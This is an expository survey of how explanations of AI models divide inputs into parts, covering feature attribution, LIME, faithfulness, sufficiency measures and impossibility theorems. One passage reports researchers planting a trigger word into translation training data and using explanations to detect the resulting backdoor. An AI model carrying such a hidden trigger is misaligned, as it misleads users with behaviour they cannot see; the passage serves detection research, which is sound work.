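# The elementary parts of explanations of AI models: when they exist and who supplies them

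## What it means to explain an output by its parts

Many explanations of AI systems are marked-up copies of the input. When a program rejects a loan application, the explanation may highlight the entries on the form that counted against the applicant. When a program finds a tumour in an X-ray, the explanation may be the same X-ray with some regions coloured in. In both cases, somebody first divided the input into parts, which are units that are assumed to be understood already and that the explanation does not divide further. Researchers have done a lot of work on scoring parts, but less on where the parts come from or whether every problem has them.

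An explanation of an AI model accounts for the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a program that takes in data and uses it to perform a task, such as predicting a value, sorting items into classes or writing text. The input is whatever someone submits, such as a sentence or an image, and the output is what the model returns, such as a label, a probability or a paragraph of text. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many simple computing nodes arranged in connected layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, along with some other numbers, until the outputs fit a body of data. These numbers are the model's parameters, and they ordinarily stay fixed after training. An activation, by contrast, is the number that one node computes for one particular input, so each new input produces a new set of activations.

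Someone who has the model on their own computer can print every parameter and every activation and still not understand the output. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) point out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already had 62 million parameters. They therefore ask for explanations in "understandable terms" that come from knowledge of the task. For a photograph, whose raw form is a grid of pixels, the terms might be patches of the image, or visual concepts such as colours and materials. For a DNA sequence, they might be motifs, the short recurring patterns that biologists already look for.

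### Scores, stand-ins and faithfulness

Feature attribution explains one output by scoring each part's influence on it. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, the method returns a score $\phi_i(x)$ for each feature. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the features may be pixels, tokens (the words or word fragments a language model reads), or "other domain-specific units". The same paper shows that researchers use much the same techniques to score training examples or components inside the network, so the parts need not belong to the input.

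The simplest way to score a feature of the input, such as a word, is to remove it and measure how the output changes. Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being negative, but only 50% once the word "dull" is deleted. Then "dull" gets a score of 40 percentage points. Other methods leave the input whole and calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. Both approaches give a narrow kind of explanation, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes from explanations that offer similar examples, rules, or a changed input that would have led to a different answer. The paper also warns against reading the scores as causes in the outside world. Most methods measure associations relative to chosen reference data, and the scores are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

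Even when everyone agrees on the features, scoring each one separately can miss how they relate to each other. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes that scoring each token by itself is still the most common way to highlight a text. In one example from the thesis, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence, and both mention the Rodney King riots. A token-by-token explanation might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but it leaves out the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence, which a fact-checker would presumably want to know about. Some methods therefore use pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer phrases, as the parts to be scored.

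A surrogate model takes a different route to the scores. It is a simple model that someone fits to imitate a complex one, often only near a single input. The usual choice is a weighted sum,

$$g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

which the analyst fits to the complex model's answers on many altered copies of the input. The weight $w_i$ then serves as the score of feature $i$. In LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, each $x_i$ is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is absent. Such a list of ones and zeros is an interpretable representation of the input. The complex model never has to see it.

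Any of these methods will produce scores for any model, but the scores are right only to the degree that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they distrust answers with silly-looking highlights, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither user performance nor human approval can measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since an explanation that simplifies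 must lose something, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of judging explanations simply faithful or unfaithful.

The usual tests erase parts and check the output. Deleting the highest-scoring parts should change the output, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. The second property is called sufficiency, the degree to which the output can be recovered from the parts alone. A known problem with erasure is that a sentence with gaps is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the gaps themselves. Heat maps, which colour each part by its score, also rely on the assumption that parts contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test is a proxy, and in 2026 Sun still counts validating such tests as an open problem.

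An erasure test deletes items from the same list that the explanation used. It can show that the scores rank those items badly, but it helps little in deciding whether a different list would have been better.

### The assumption that there are parts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, state openly what most work leaves unsaid. They wanted to explain models whose outputs are compound objects, such as translated sentences, where the output needs dividing as much as the input does. They assume nothing about the possible inputs and outputs "except that their elements admit a feature-set representation":

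$$x = \{x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n\}, \qquad y = \{y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m\}.$$

Sentences, graphs and images can all be written as sets of elements, since anything a computer stores is a finite list of numbers. Treating them this way therefore requires almost no mathematical assumption. But the claim that these elements can explain an output is a strong one, because a link between $x_3$ and $y_5$ is informative only to someone who knows what $x_3$ and $y_5$ are.

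The simplest test case is pronunciation. The CMU dictionary, which lists about 130,000 English words with their phonemes (the distinct sounds of speech), serves as the model. Given the letters of "boolean", it returns B UW0 L IY1 AH0 N, where the digits mark stress. An English speaker can easily match the letters to the phonemes: *b* to B, *oo* to UW0, *l* to L, *e* to IY1, *a* to AH0 and *n* to N. The method has to find such links only by looking up words and comparing the results.

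It begins with neighbours, real words from the dictionary that differ from "boolean" by at most two single-letter edits. For each neighbour it records which of the original letters are still there and which of the original phonemes come back. Then, for each phoneme $y_j$, it fits a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns weighted evidence into a probability:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_j^{\top}\phi_x(\tilde{x})\right).$$

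Here $\tilde{x}$ is a neighbouring word and $\tilde{y}$ its pronunciation. The vector $\phi_x(\tilde{x})$ marks with ones and zeros which of the original letters remain, and $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Each weight $\theta_{ij}$ measures how well the presence of letter $i$ predicts phoneme $j$, and the fitting procedure gives a margin of error for each weight.

The word "boolean" has seven letters and six phonemes, which makes 42 possible links, too many to read. So the method divides the letters and phonemes into clusters by cutting links with as little total weight as possible, allowing for the margins of error. Each cluster joins a group of letters to a group of phonemes, and the clusters together form the explanation. The analyst decides how finely to divide them.

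To check the links, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola drew 100 words at random from the dictionary and marked by hand which letters go with which phonemes. They compared their method with a dedicated alignment system, software built to match up the elements of two sequences, which had trained on the entire dictionary. Their method's error rate was ten points higher, a respectable result for a method that was not designed to produce one-to-one alignments and used only the near neighbours of each word. However, this was an easy case, which they chose because people already know the answer.

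The test was easy partly because the dictionary supplied both alphabets. Nobody had to discover that written English consists of letters, and linguists had divided speech into phonemes long before the experiment. If the output were a sound recording instead, it would still fit the formula $y = \{y_1, \dots, y_m\}$, because a recording is a list of many thousands of air-pressure measurements per second. The method could in principle link the letter *b* to measurement number 4,017, but no one would learn anything from that link.

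When the parts are the right ones, though, this kind of explanation can reveal real faults. In another experiment, the same researchers planted a fault by adding "However" to the start of the English translations of about 6,000 French sentences that use the informal *tu*. They then mixed these with a million ordinary sentence pairs without that word. A translation model trained on this mixture used *tu* when translating "However, you might think this is good" into French. The explanation showed a strong link between "However" and *tu*, which has no basis in grammar, and removing "However" switched the translation back to the formal register. Here the fault was tied to a single word and the parts of the explanation were words. It is less clear what the method would have shown if the fault had involved, say, sentence rhythm.

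When a model writes text, each token it produces becomes input for the next, so someone also has to decide which tokens count as parts of an explanation. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is eligible for a score, much of the credit for *noir* goes to "Le chien est", which helps the model predict what kind of word comes next. If only the tokens of the request are eligible, the credit goes to "black". Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. On 120 factual questions, one model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution when they were eligible, while the question received 25%. A user who takes scores that include the model's own tokens as a measure of the request's influence will underestimate that influence.

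### Units that a reader can hold

A part also has to suit the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". The term draws on psychology, where chunking means grouping separate items of information into larger ones. How people do this depends on their experience. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, while another reader may see two unrelated entries in a patient's record.

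Doshi-Velez and Kim ask what form chunks take, how many an explanation can contain, and whether they are composed into larger structures. Chunks could be raw features, or derived ones that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases or "chair" for a collection of pixels. They could also be prototypes, which are typical cases that stand for many others. The number an explanation can contain presumably depends on their form, since a prototype carries far more information than a feature, and ten prototypes may be harder to take in than ten features. An explanation might also define a new chunk out of raw units and then use only the new one, which spares the reader some work. Two further questions are how chunks interact and how well people cope with uncertainty about them. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer all of this as hypotheses for experiments with people,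 and the paper reports no such experiments.

One difficulty is that the model may work with neither the elements $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formula, which depend on how someone wrote the input down, nor chunks, which depend on the reader.

The word "cell" is one example of how loosely people speak about parts. In a table, a cell is one entry, such as an applicant's income. On a game board, it is a square, and an explanation of a chess program's move may score each square. In a tissue sample, it is a living cell, which an explanation of a diagnosis may single out. All three have served as parts of explanations. Tables and boards are already divided into cells, but some person or program has to outline the cells in a picture of tissue.

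Parts can come from five sources. The data format often provides them ready-made, as words, pixels or table entries. Domain experts can define them, as pathologists do when they decide what counts as a cell nucleus on a slide. People, and more recently language models, can name concepts such as "striped", which need not correspond to any one region of the input. Algorithms can learn parts from a collection of data without anyone naming them beforehand. Finally, researchers can look for parts inside the network, among its neurons or in patterns across many of them, although *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cautions that the components designers give a network are not its natural parts.

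## When a problem can be explained in terms of parts

An entry on a loan form works so well as a part of an explanation that it is easy to overlook the conditions it has to meet. There are five, and researchers have mostly stated them separately.

1. **The reader understands each part alone.** This is the idea behind Doshi-Velez and Kim's cognitive chunks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that a chunk should have a limited size, so that a longer input gives more chunks and not bigger ones.
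2. **A procedure finds the part in any input.** LIME needs this, because someone or something has to fill in its list of ones and zeros.
3. **One part can change while the input stays meaningful.** Every method that learns from altered copies of an input relies on this, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for copies that stay close to the original in meaning.
4. **The output can be recovered from the parts.** This is sufficiency, for which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure.
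5. **The rule from parts to output is short.** Doshi-Velez and Kim raise the matter when they ask how many chunks an explanation can hold. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, make it a formal goal by looking for the fewest combinations of parts that reproduce the output.

If the rule did not have to be short, sufficiency would always be easy to achieve. The full list of words in a review, in order, would be enough to recover a classifier's output, because the classifier itself could serve as the rule.

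### Five cases

The pronunciation dictionary comes close to meeting all five conditions. Readers know the letters, a program can find them, and together they determine the entry. Changing one letter is harder, because the altered word may not be in the dictionary. To alter whole sentences, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a point in an abstract space and turns nearby points back into similar sentences. They expected an ordinary autoencoder to fail at this, since a small step in its space can lead to a completely different sentence. The rule is short only in the neighbourhood of one word. The same letter stands for different phonemes depending on the letters around it, so a rule for all of English would need a long list of exceptions.

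In "not good", both words are familiar and easy to find, and deleting "not" leaves a sensible text. The difficulty is in the rule for how "not" changes "good". *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) gives "good" a sentiment score of 0.556, where scores below zero are negative. If "not" flipped the sign, "not good" would score −0.556. But most negating expressions lowered positive words by 0.8 to 1.0 points, which would put "not good" somewhere between −0.24 and −0.44. A fixed shift is also only roughly right, because words with similar scores, such as "easy", "good" and "better", can form negated phrases with very different scores.

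It is also unclear what score "good" should get inside "not good". In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) studied a network that reads reviews word by word. One of their examples is the phrase "used to be my favorite". Existing methods gave "favorite" a negative or neutral score in this phrase, although the word alone is strongly positive. Their method separates a phrase's own contribution from contributions that involve the words around it. It scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is how a person would probably explain the sentence. The network classified 87.2% of film reviews correctly, but a simpler model that only adds up word meanings still classified 83.2% correctly, so most reviews can be classified without considering how words combine.

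Exclusive-or is a harder case, although it looks simpler. Two switches on a staircase control one lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. The switches meet all five conditions: anyone can understand them, find them and flip them, and the rule fits in half a sentence. Yet there is no sensible way to give each switch its own credit. Write $f(a,b)$ for the lamp, with 1 for up and for on. Starting from both switches down, raising either one alone adds 1, but raising both adds nothing. To make the sum come out right, the pair needs a term of its own:

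$$I(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2.$$

The sum is now correct, $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, but the −2 comes from the two switches together, not from either one alone. The Shapley value, which averages each part's added effect over all orders of adding the parts, splits the −2 evenly and gives both switches a score of 0. A switch with no wires attached would also get 0. So a problem can have a good explanation in terms of parts even when no list of scores for those parts is informative.

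The overall brightness of a photograph is a part with no location, so a heat map cannot show it. Yet people understand brightness, a program can compute it by averaging the pixels, and one can darken a picture without ruining it. In the user study described in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heat maps talked more about legs, tails and outlines, while those who did not talked more about background and colour. The paper suggests adding measures of the whole image, such as brightness or contrast.

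Listing brightness as a part may not be enough, however. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and lightening half of the vehicle pictures. On new pictures with the same pattern, the networks scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their score fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer went with the class, so they had clearly come to rely on it. The researchers used a colour format with a separate channel for lightness and measured how much of the total importance five attribution methods assigned to that channel. With four of the methods, the share rose for bright test pictures and fell for dark ones, and it hardly depended on whether the network had learned to use lightness.

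Go has clear parts, but each means little on its own. Each point on the board is empty or holds a black or white stone, while players think in shapes made of many stones. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) lists some of their terms. A program could find a wall, which is a line of adjacent stones, but it is not obvious how it would find *sente*, a general state of influence or tempo.

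Zhou and colleagues tried to extract the shapes from KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. They took ten stones from a position, five of each colour, and treated the rest of the board as fixed background. Then they applied the calculation from the staircase lamp to sets of any size:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T).$$

Here $v(x_T)$ is the network's estimate of White's advantage when only the stones in $T$ remain out of the ten, and $I(S)$ is the effect that appears only when all the stones in $S$ are present. Zhou and colleagues also allowed for effects that appear when any one stone in a set is present. They found that 80 to 85% of the combinations had almost no effect, and they call this result sparse. But ten stones form 1,024 sets, so at least 150 shapes remain, which is a lot for an explanation of ten stones. Most of the shapes with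 strong effects contained many stones. In one example, shapes of three stones carried over to a different position, but a shape of eight did not. Removing stones also skewed KataGo's estimates when one colour was left far outnumbering the other, because real games have similar numbers of black and white stones.

### Measuring sufficiency

The parts in the measure by Yeh and colleagues are concepts, each of which they represent as a direction in the space of a network's activations. They cut the network $f$ in two. The first half turns the input into activations, and the second half, $h$, turns activations into class probabilities. For each patch of the input, a concept's score is the degree to which the activations point in its direction, with scores below a threshold set to zero. The list of all these scores is $v_c(x)$. A decoder $g$ then tries to rebuild the activations from the list,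 and $h$ finishes the job. The sufficiency of the concepts $c_1, \dots, c_m$ is

$$\eta_f(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big] - a_r},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The numerator is the best accuracy that any decoder can reach from the concept scores, above chance. The denominator is the accuracy of the original network, above chance. Nobody can try every decoder, so Yeh and colleagues train one, a small network with 500 hidden units, and leave $h$ as it is. If the training misses the best decoder, the estimate comes out too low.

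Suppose a network sorts reviews into two classes and gets 90% right, and the best decoder gets 80% right from the concept scores. Then $\eta = (0.8 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.75$. For the staircase lamp, both switches together give $\eta = 1$, while one switch alone gives 0, because the lamp is on half the time whichever way that switch is set. Yeh and colleagues make the same point with exclusive-or on $m$ inputs, where someone who knows all but one of the inputs can still only guess the output. Sufficiency is therefore a property of a whole set of parts.

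Because the formula compares accuracies, a set of concepts could reach $\eta = 1$ without reproducing the network's own errors, which are often what people want explained. For example, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on a fifth of all inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

A more serious objection is that a powerful decoder can recover the output from meaningless parts. If we use as many random directions as the activation space has dimensions and drop the threshold, the scores are just the activations in different coordinates, so a decoder can convert them back exactly and $\eta$ is 1. Because the formula allows any decoder, even a serial number for each image would pass, although a decoder trained in the ordinary way could not decode the serial numbers of images it had never seen.

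On a collection of film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a sufficiency of 0.97. The decoder receives four scores for every stretch of ten words in the review, so it has far more than four numbers to use. They acknowledge that a set of concepts can score high and still make no sense to people, and they suggest that the network may then be using concepts that are hard to explain. The high score may also be due mostly to the decoder rather than the concepts.

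A test that needs no decoder gives better evidence for the film-review concepts. Yeh and colleagues added five snippets typical of one concept, direct criticism of the film, to the end of each test review. The network's average score for a positive review fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Adding five random sentences lowered it only to 0.498.

The selection of parts can also reveal the answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that classifies an image using groups of patches it selects. A second network, trained to guess the label from only the outlines of these groups, was right 0.1% of the time, which is chance. With groups from one competing method, it was right 13.4% of the time, so the shapes of those groups contained part of the answer.

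### How far single scores must err

You and colleagues also prove that separate scores for features must be wrong when the features act jointly. Suppose each feature $i$ has a score $\alpha_i$. If the scores are right, then deleting a set $S$ of features should lower the output by the sum of their scores. The deletion error is the gap between the real fall and the predicted one:

$$\mathrm{DelErr}(S) = \Big|\, f^*(x) - f^*(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big|.$$

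Here $f^*$ is the true function and $x_{\neg S}$ is the input with $S$ set to zero.

The simplest case is a safe that opens only with two keys, $f^*(x) = x_1x_2$. With both keys present the output is 1, and taking away the first key, the second or both makes it 0. The real fall is 1 each time, so the total error over the three deletions is

$$|1-\alpha_1| + |1-\alpha_2| + |1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2|.$$

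Let $s = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. By the triangle inequality, the first two terms add up to at least $|2-s|$, so the total is at least $|2-s| + |1-s|$. This is at least 1, because it is the sum of the distances from $s$ to 2 and from $s$ to 1. Scores of 1 and 1 are wrong only for the double deletion, by 1, and scores of ½ and ½ are wrong only for the single deletions, by ½ each. If the two keys instead form one group with a score of 1, every deletion breaks the group, so the predicted fall is always 1 and the error is zero.

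With more keys the total grows quickly. You and colleagues computed the smallest possible total for 2 to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve, and stated the exponential growth as a conjecture. For a plain product, one can find the minimum by hand. The total error is convex and treats all features alike, so equal scores $a$ are as good as any, and there are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to delete $k$ of $d$ features. This gives

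$$\min_a \sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k}\,|1-ka| = \binom{d}{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1,$$

which is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty. These totals look worse than they are, because the number of possible deletions doubles with every added feature. The average error per deletion actually falls, from 0.33 with two features to 0.25 with ten and 0.18 with twenty. That is still a lot for an output that is always 0 or 1.

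For a product, scores for single features produce less error when features are added to an empty input than when they are removed from a full one. The product stays at 0 until every feature has been added, so scores of zero are wrong only at the last step. For this reason, You and colleagues prove a second bound for a sum of two products that share some features, where insertion errors accumulate too. They call the features in these examples correlated, but the proofs depend on how the function combines the features, not on how often the features occur together in data.

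They also show that for any polynomial, one group for each set of features that are multiplied together is enough for zero error. For a product of 300 features, that means a single group of all 300, so the explanation is exact but shows only that the features mattered together.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that using scores to infer what would happen if a feature changed can be no better than random guessing. People often use scores this way, as when a rejected applicant sees a high score for income and concludes that a little more income would help.

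They make two assumptions about the method. First, it must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input, or its average output over several reference inputs. (Yeh and colleagues use "completeness" in an unrelated sense.) Second, it must be linear, so that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfies both assumptions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the reference to the input. The class of possible models must also be moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

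The problem arises even in a model with one feature $z$. Let the reference be $z = 0$ and the applicant's value $z = 3$. Compare the model $f(z) = z$ with a model $g$ that equals $2z$ up to $z = 2$ and $6 - z$ after that. Both give 0 at the reference and 3 for the applicant, so any complete method gives $z$ a score of 3 in both. Yet a slightly higher $z$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Someone who sees the score and answers with probability $p$ that a slightly higher $z$ would raise the output is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1-p$. Their average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

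This is a worst case: the theorems show that a rich class contains models like $g$, but how often training produces them remains an empirical question. For a definite question of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend the simpler approach of changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the answer. The reference matters in any case, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that researchers should publish it, along with their other choices, next to every heat map.

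The theorems still apply when the parts act separately, because one can add up several one-feature functions shaped like $f$ or $g$, and the argument works for each of them. The theorems don't apply if every function has a constant slope, because dividing the score by the distance from the reference then gives the slope everywhere.

When parts are either present or absent and act separately, each part's score is exactly the effect of removing it, provided the reference is the input with all parts absent. This is because a function with only two possible inputs is always a straight line. However, such scores can only describe the effect of having income or no income, not of having a little more. If the parts act jointly, the scores may not show what removing a part would do. With both switches up, each switch has a Shapley value of 0 for both the staircase lamp and a broken lamp that never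 lights, but flipping one switch turns on only the staircase lamp.

One score per feature cannot fully describe even a weighted sum, because a sum over $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, including the constant $b$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses this mismatch to prove that no map with one score per feature can both depend only on the model's local formula and account for the whole output.

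Changing the parts does help with one other impossibility result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking of features by importance cannot be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, as a person's height and arm span do. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, one on height and the other on arm span. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then differ between them, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models, and one that leaves the two features unranked is incomplete. Merging them into one part, "body size", would remove the conflict, but the explanation would no longer show which of the two a particular model used.

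### Variables, causes and mechanisms

A part is easy to confuse with an input variable, which is one of the numbers the model receives. KataGo receives a block of numbers that encodes the board, and Zhou and colleagues mention in a footnote that they treat the stones as its input only for simplicity. Another experiment by Clark and colleagues shows why the difference matters. They put a bright, translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs, and the attribution methods gave the marked area about twice the average importance. Then they reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures were the same, and networks trained on them classified about as well as before. But two of the five methods now gave the area less importance when it carried the watermark than when it did not, so their scores depended on how the pictures were encoded.

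A part also doesn't have to be a cause in the world. In one version of the experiment, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried the watermark. The networks learned to use it, and their performance dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both. The watermark was part of the reason the networks answered "dog", although it had not made any animal a dog. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make this distinction by describing their links as causal only "under the black-box model".

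A model can even benefit from using a part that has no statistical connection with the answer. If the watermark appears equally often on cats and dogs, it carries no information about the animal. But where it covers the fur, a good network has to recognise it to discount it. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. A high score for the watermark would then be faithful to the network, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the watermark indicates the species.

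A part of an explanation need not correspond to a component of the model's mechanism. A circuit for the staircase lamp can check for "either switch up, but not both", or for "the first up and the second down, or the reverse". The parts and the rule are the same for both circuits, but the wiring is different. Zhou and colleagues' formula uses only KataGo's outputs on altered boards, and it would produce a list of shapes for any function of ten stones. The list correctly describes how the output varies, but it is not evidence that anything inside the network detects those shapes. The CMU dictionary is the extreme case. Its links between letters and phonemes are real, but it looks up whole words and has no component that turns *oo* into UW0.

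## Words, pixels and table entries: parts that come with the data

The parts that are easiest to obtain are those the data format already suggests. A text has words, an image has patches of similar colour, and a table has columns. LIME uses all three, and its choices have become defaults for much later work.

### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues describe every input in two ways. The original description $x$ is in whatever form the model takes, such as three colour values per pixel. The interpretable representation $x'$ has one entry for each part of the input. All entries are 1 for the unaltered input, and changing an entry to 0 switches that part off.

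Suppose a classifier gives the three-word review "slow but lovely" an 80% chance of being positive. LIME makes altered copies by keeping a random selection of the words, and the number of words it keeps is random too. It turns each list back into a text, queries the classifier, and records the answer. Copies that resemble the original count for more, according to the weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

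where $D$ is a distance (for text, one based on the angle between the two lists) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Then LIME looks for the weighted sum $g$ that makes the total weighted error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

as small as possible. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and invented answers from the classifier, the calculation looks like this:

| Text | List | Classifier | Weight | Fitted sum |
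|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow but lovely | 1 1 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| but lovely | 0 1 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| slow lovely | 1 0 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| slow but | 1 1 0 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| lovely | 0 0 1 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| but | 0 1 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| slow | 1 0 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The best sum is 0.27 − 0.14 for "slow" + 0.08 for "but" + 0.58 for "lovely". It is within 0.03 of the classifier's output for the first four texts and up to 0.15 off for the single words, which have little weight in the fit. The explanation is "local" because it holds near the original review but may not hold elsewhere.

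A long review would produce hundreds of weights, so LIME also limits the explanation to $K$ parts. It chooses them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, then refits the sum with only those parts. With $K = 2$, LIME drops "but", and the weights become −0.16 for "slow" and 0.55 for "lovely".

The procedure needs only the model's outputs. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

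### Deleting words

Spaces and punctuation mark most of the boundaries between parts of a text, though an analyst may merge "film" and "films", drop words like "the", or treat pairs of words as single parts. By default, LIME uses a bag of words, in which one entry stands for every occurrence of a word and the surrogate does not use word order.

Switching off a word means deleting it. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, compare text, images and tables and consider text the most natural of the three because deletion needs no substitute. They attribute this more to the classifiers, which accept texts of any length, than to the representation. Deletion is well defined, but it can still produce odd inputs such as "slow lovely", a problem that erasure tests also have. Sokol and Flach ran no experiments on text because they thought it can be prepared in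 too many ways for a narrow study to be useful.

### Painting over superpixels

A photograph has nothing like the spaces between words, so an algorithm has to draw the boundaries. It usually groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels, which don't necessarily match objects or parts of objects.

Removing a superpixel is also harder than deleting a word, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. Sokol and Flach therefore call removal "ill-defined" for images. Software can only replace the region's pixels with other values, and the result depends on which values are used.

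One of their examples is a photograph of a husky in the snow, which a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They divided the photograph into 11 superpixels and covered all but one. Painting the covered superpixels black lowered the probability to 15%. Giving each a different random colour lowered it only to 56%, because the borders between the colours still traced the outlines in the picture. Giving each its own average colour lowered it only to 78%, so the classifier could still recognise the dog in the resulting coarse mosaic, even though covering the ten superpixels was supposed to remove them.

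To test whether this was typical, Sokol and Flach took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and scaled them to 256 by 256 pixels. They cut them into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels and tried eleven ways of colouring over these, including black, white, pink, the average colour and several kinds of random colour. For each one, they covered more and more superpixels, making 100 random selections of superpixels at every step, and measured how far the classifier's probability moved from its original value.

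Filling each superpixel with its average colour hid less than any other strategy. The other ten hid almost the same amount, although giving each superpixel its own random colour hid slightly less than using one colour for all. The gap between average colour and the rest widened with more superpixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a small superpixel is already nearly uniform, and filling it with its average colour barely changes it. Dividing the image more finely therefore made this kind of removal less effective, even though one might expect it to give a more precise explanation.

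Sokol and Flach describe LIME as switching off a superpixel by filling it with its average colour. If this hardly changes the region, the region will get a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. This is most likely with blurred backgrounds, clear skies and snow.

In LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the superpixels that LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

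Sokol and Flach doubt these explanations because a snowy patch filled with its average colour is off-white and still looks like snow. The objection is sound as a general warning, but how far it applies to this study is less clear. The 2016 paper describes switched-off superpixels as greyed out, and the students did name the feature that the researchers had planted. If the study did use average colours, they should have made the snow look less important than it was.

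No colour works for every picture. White performed about as well as black on average, but it would be a poor choice for a photo of a husky in the snow, and the classifier might mistake blue for sky or water. Sokol and Flach mention filling the gap with a plausible background or covering it with another object. Both methods work best when each superpixel is a complete object, which the default algorithms don't ensure.

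### Cutting columns into ranges

Sokol and Flach consider tables the most complicated case, even though their columns are already labelled. A column such as "occupation" can be used as it is, but a numerical column must first be divided into ranges because a list of ones and zeros cannot hold its values directly.

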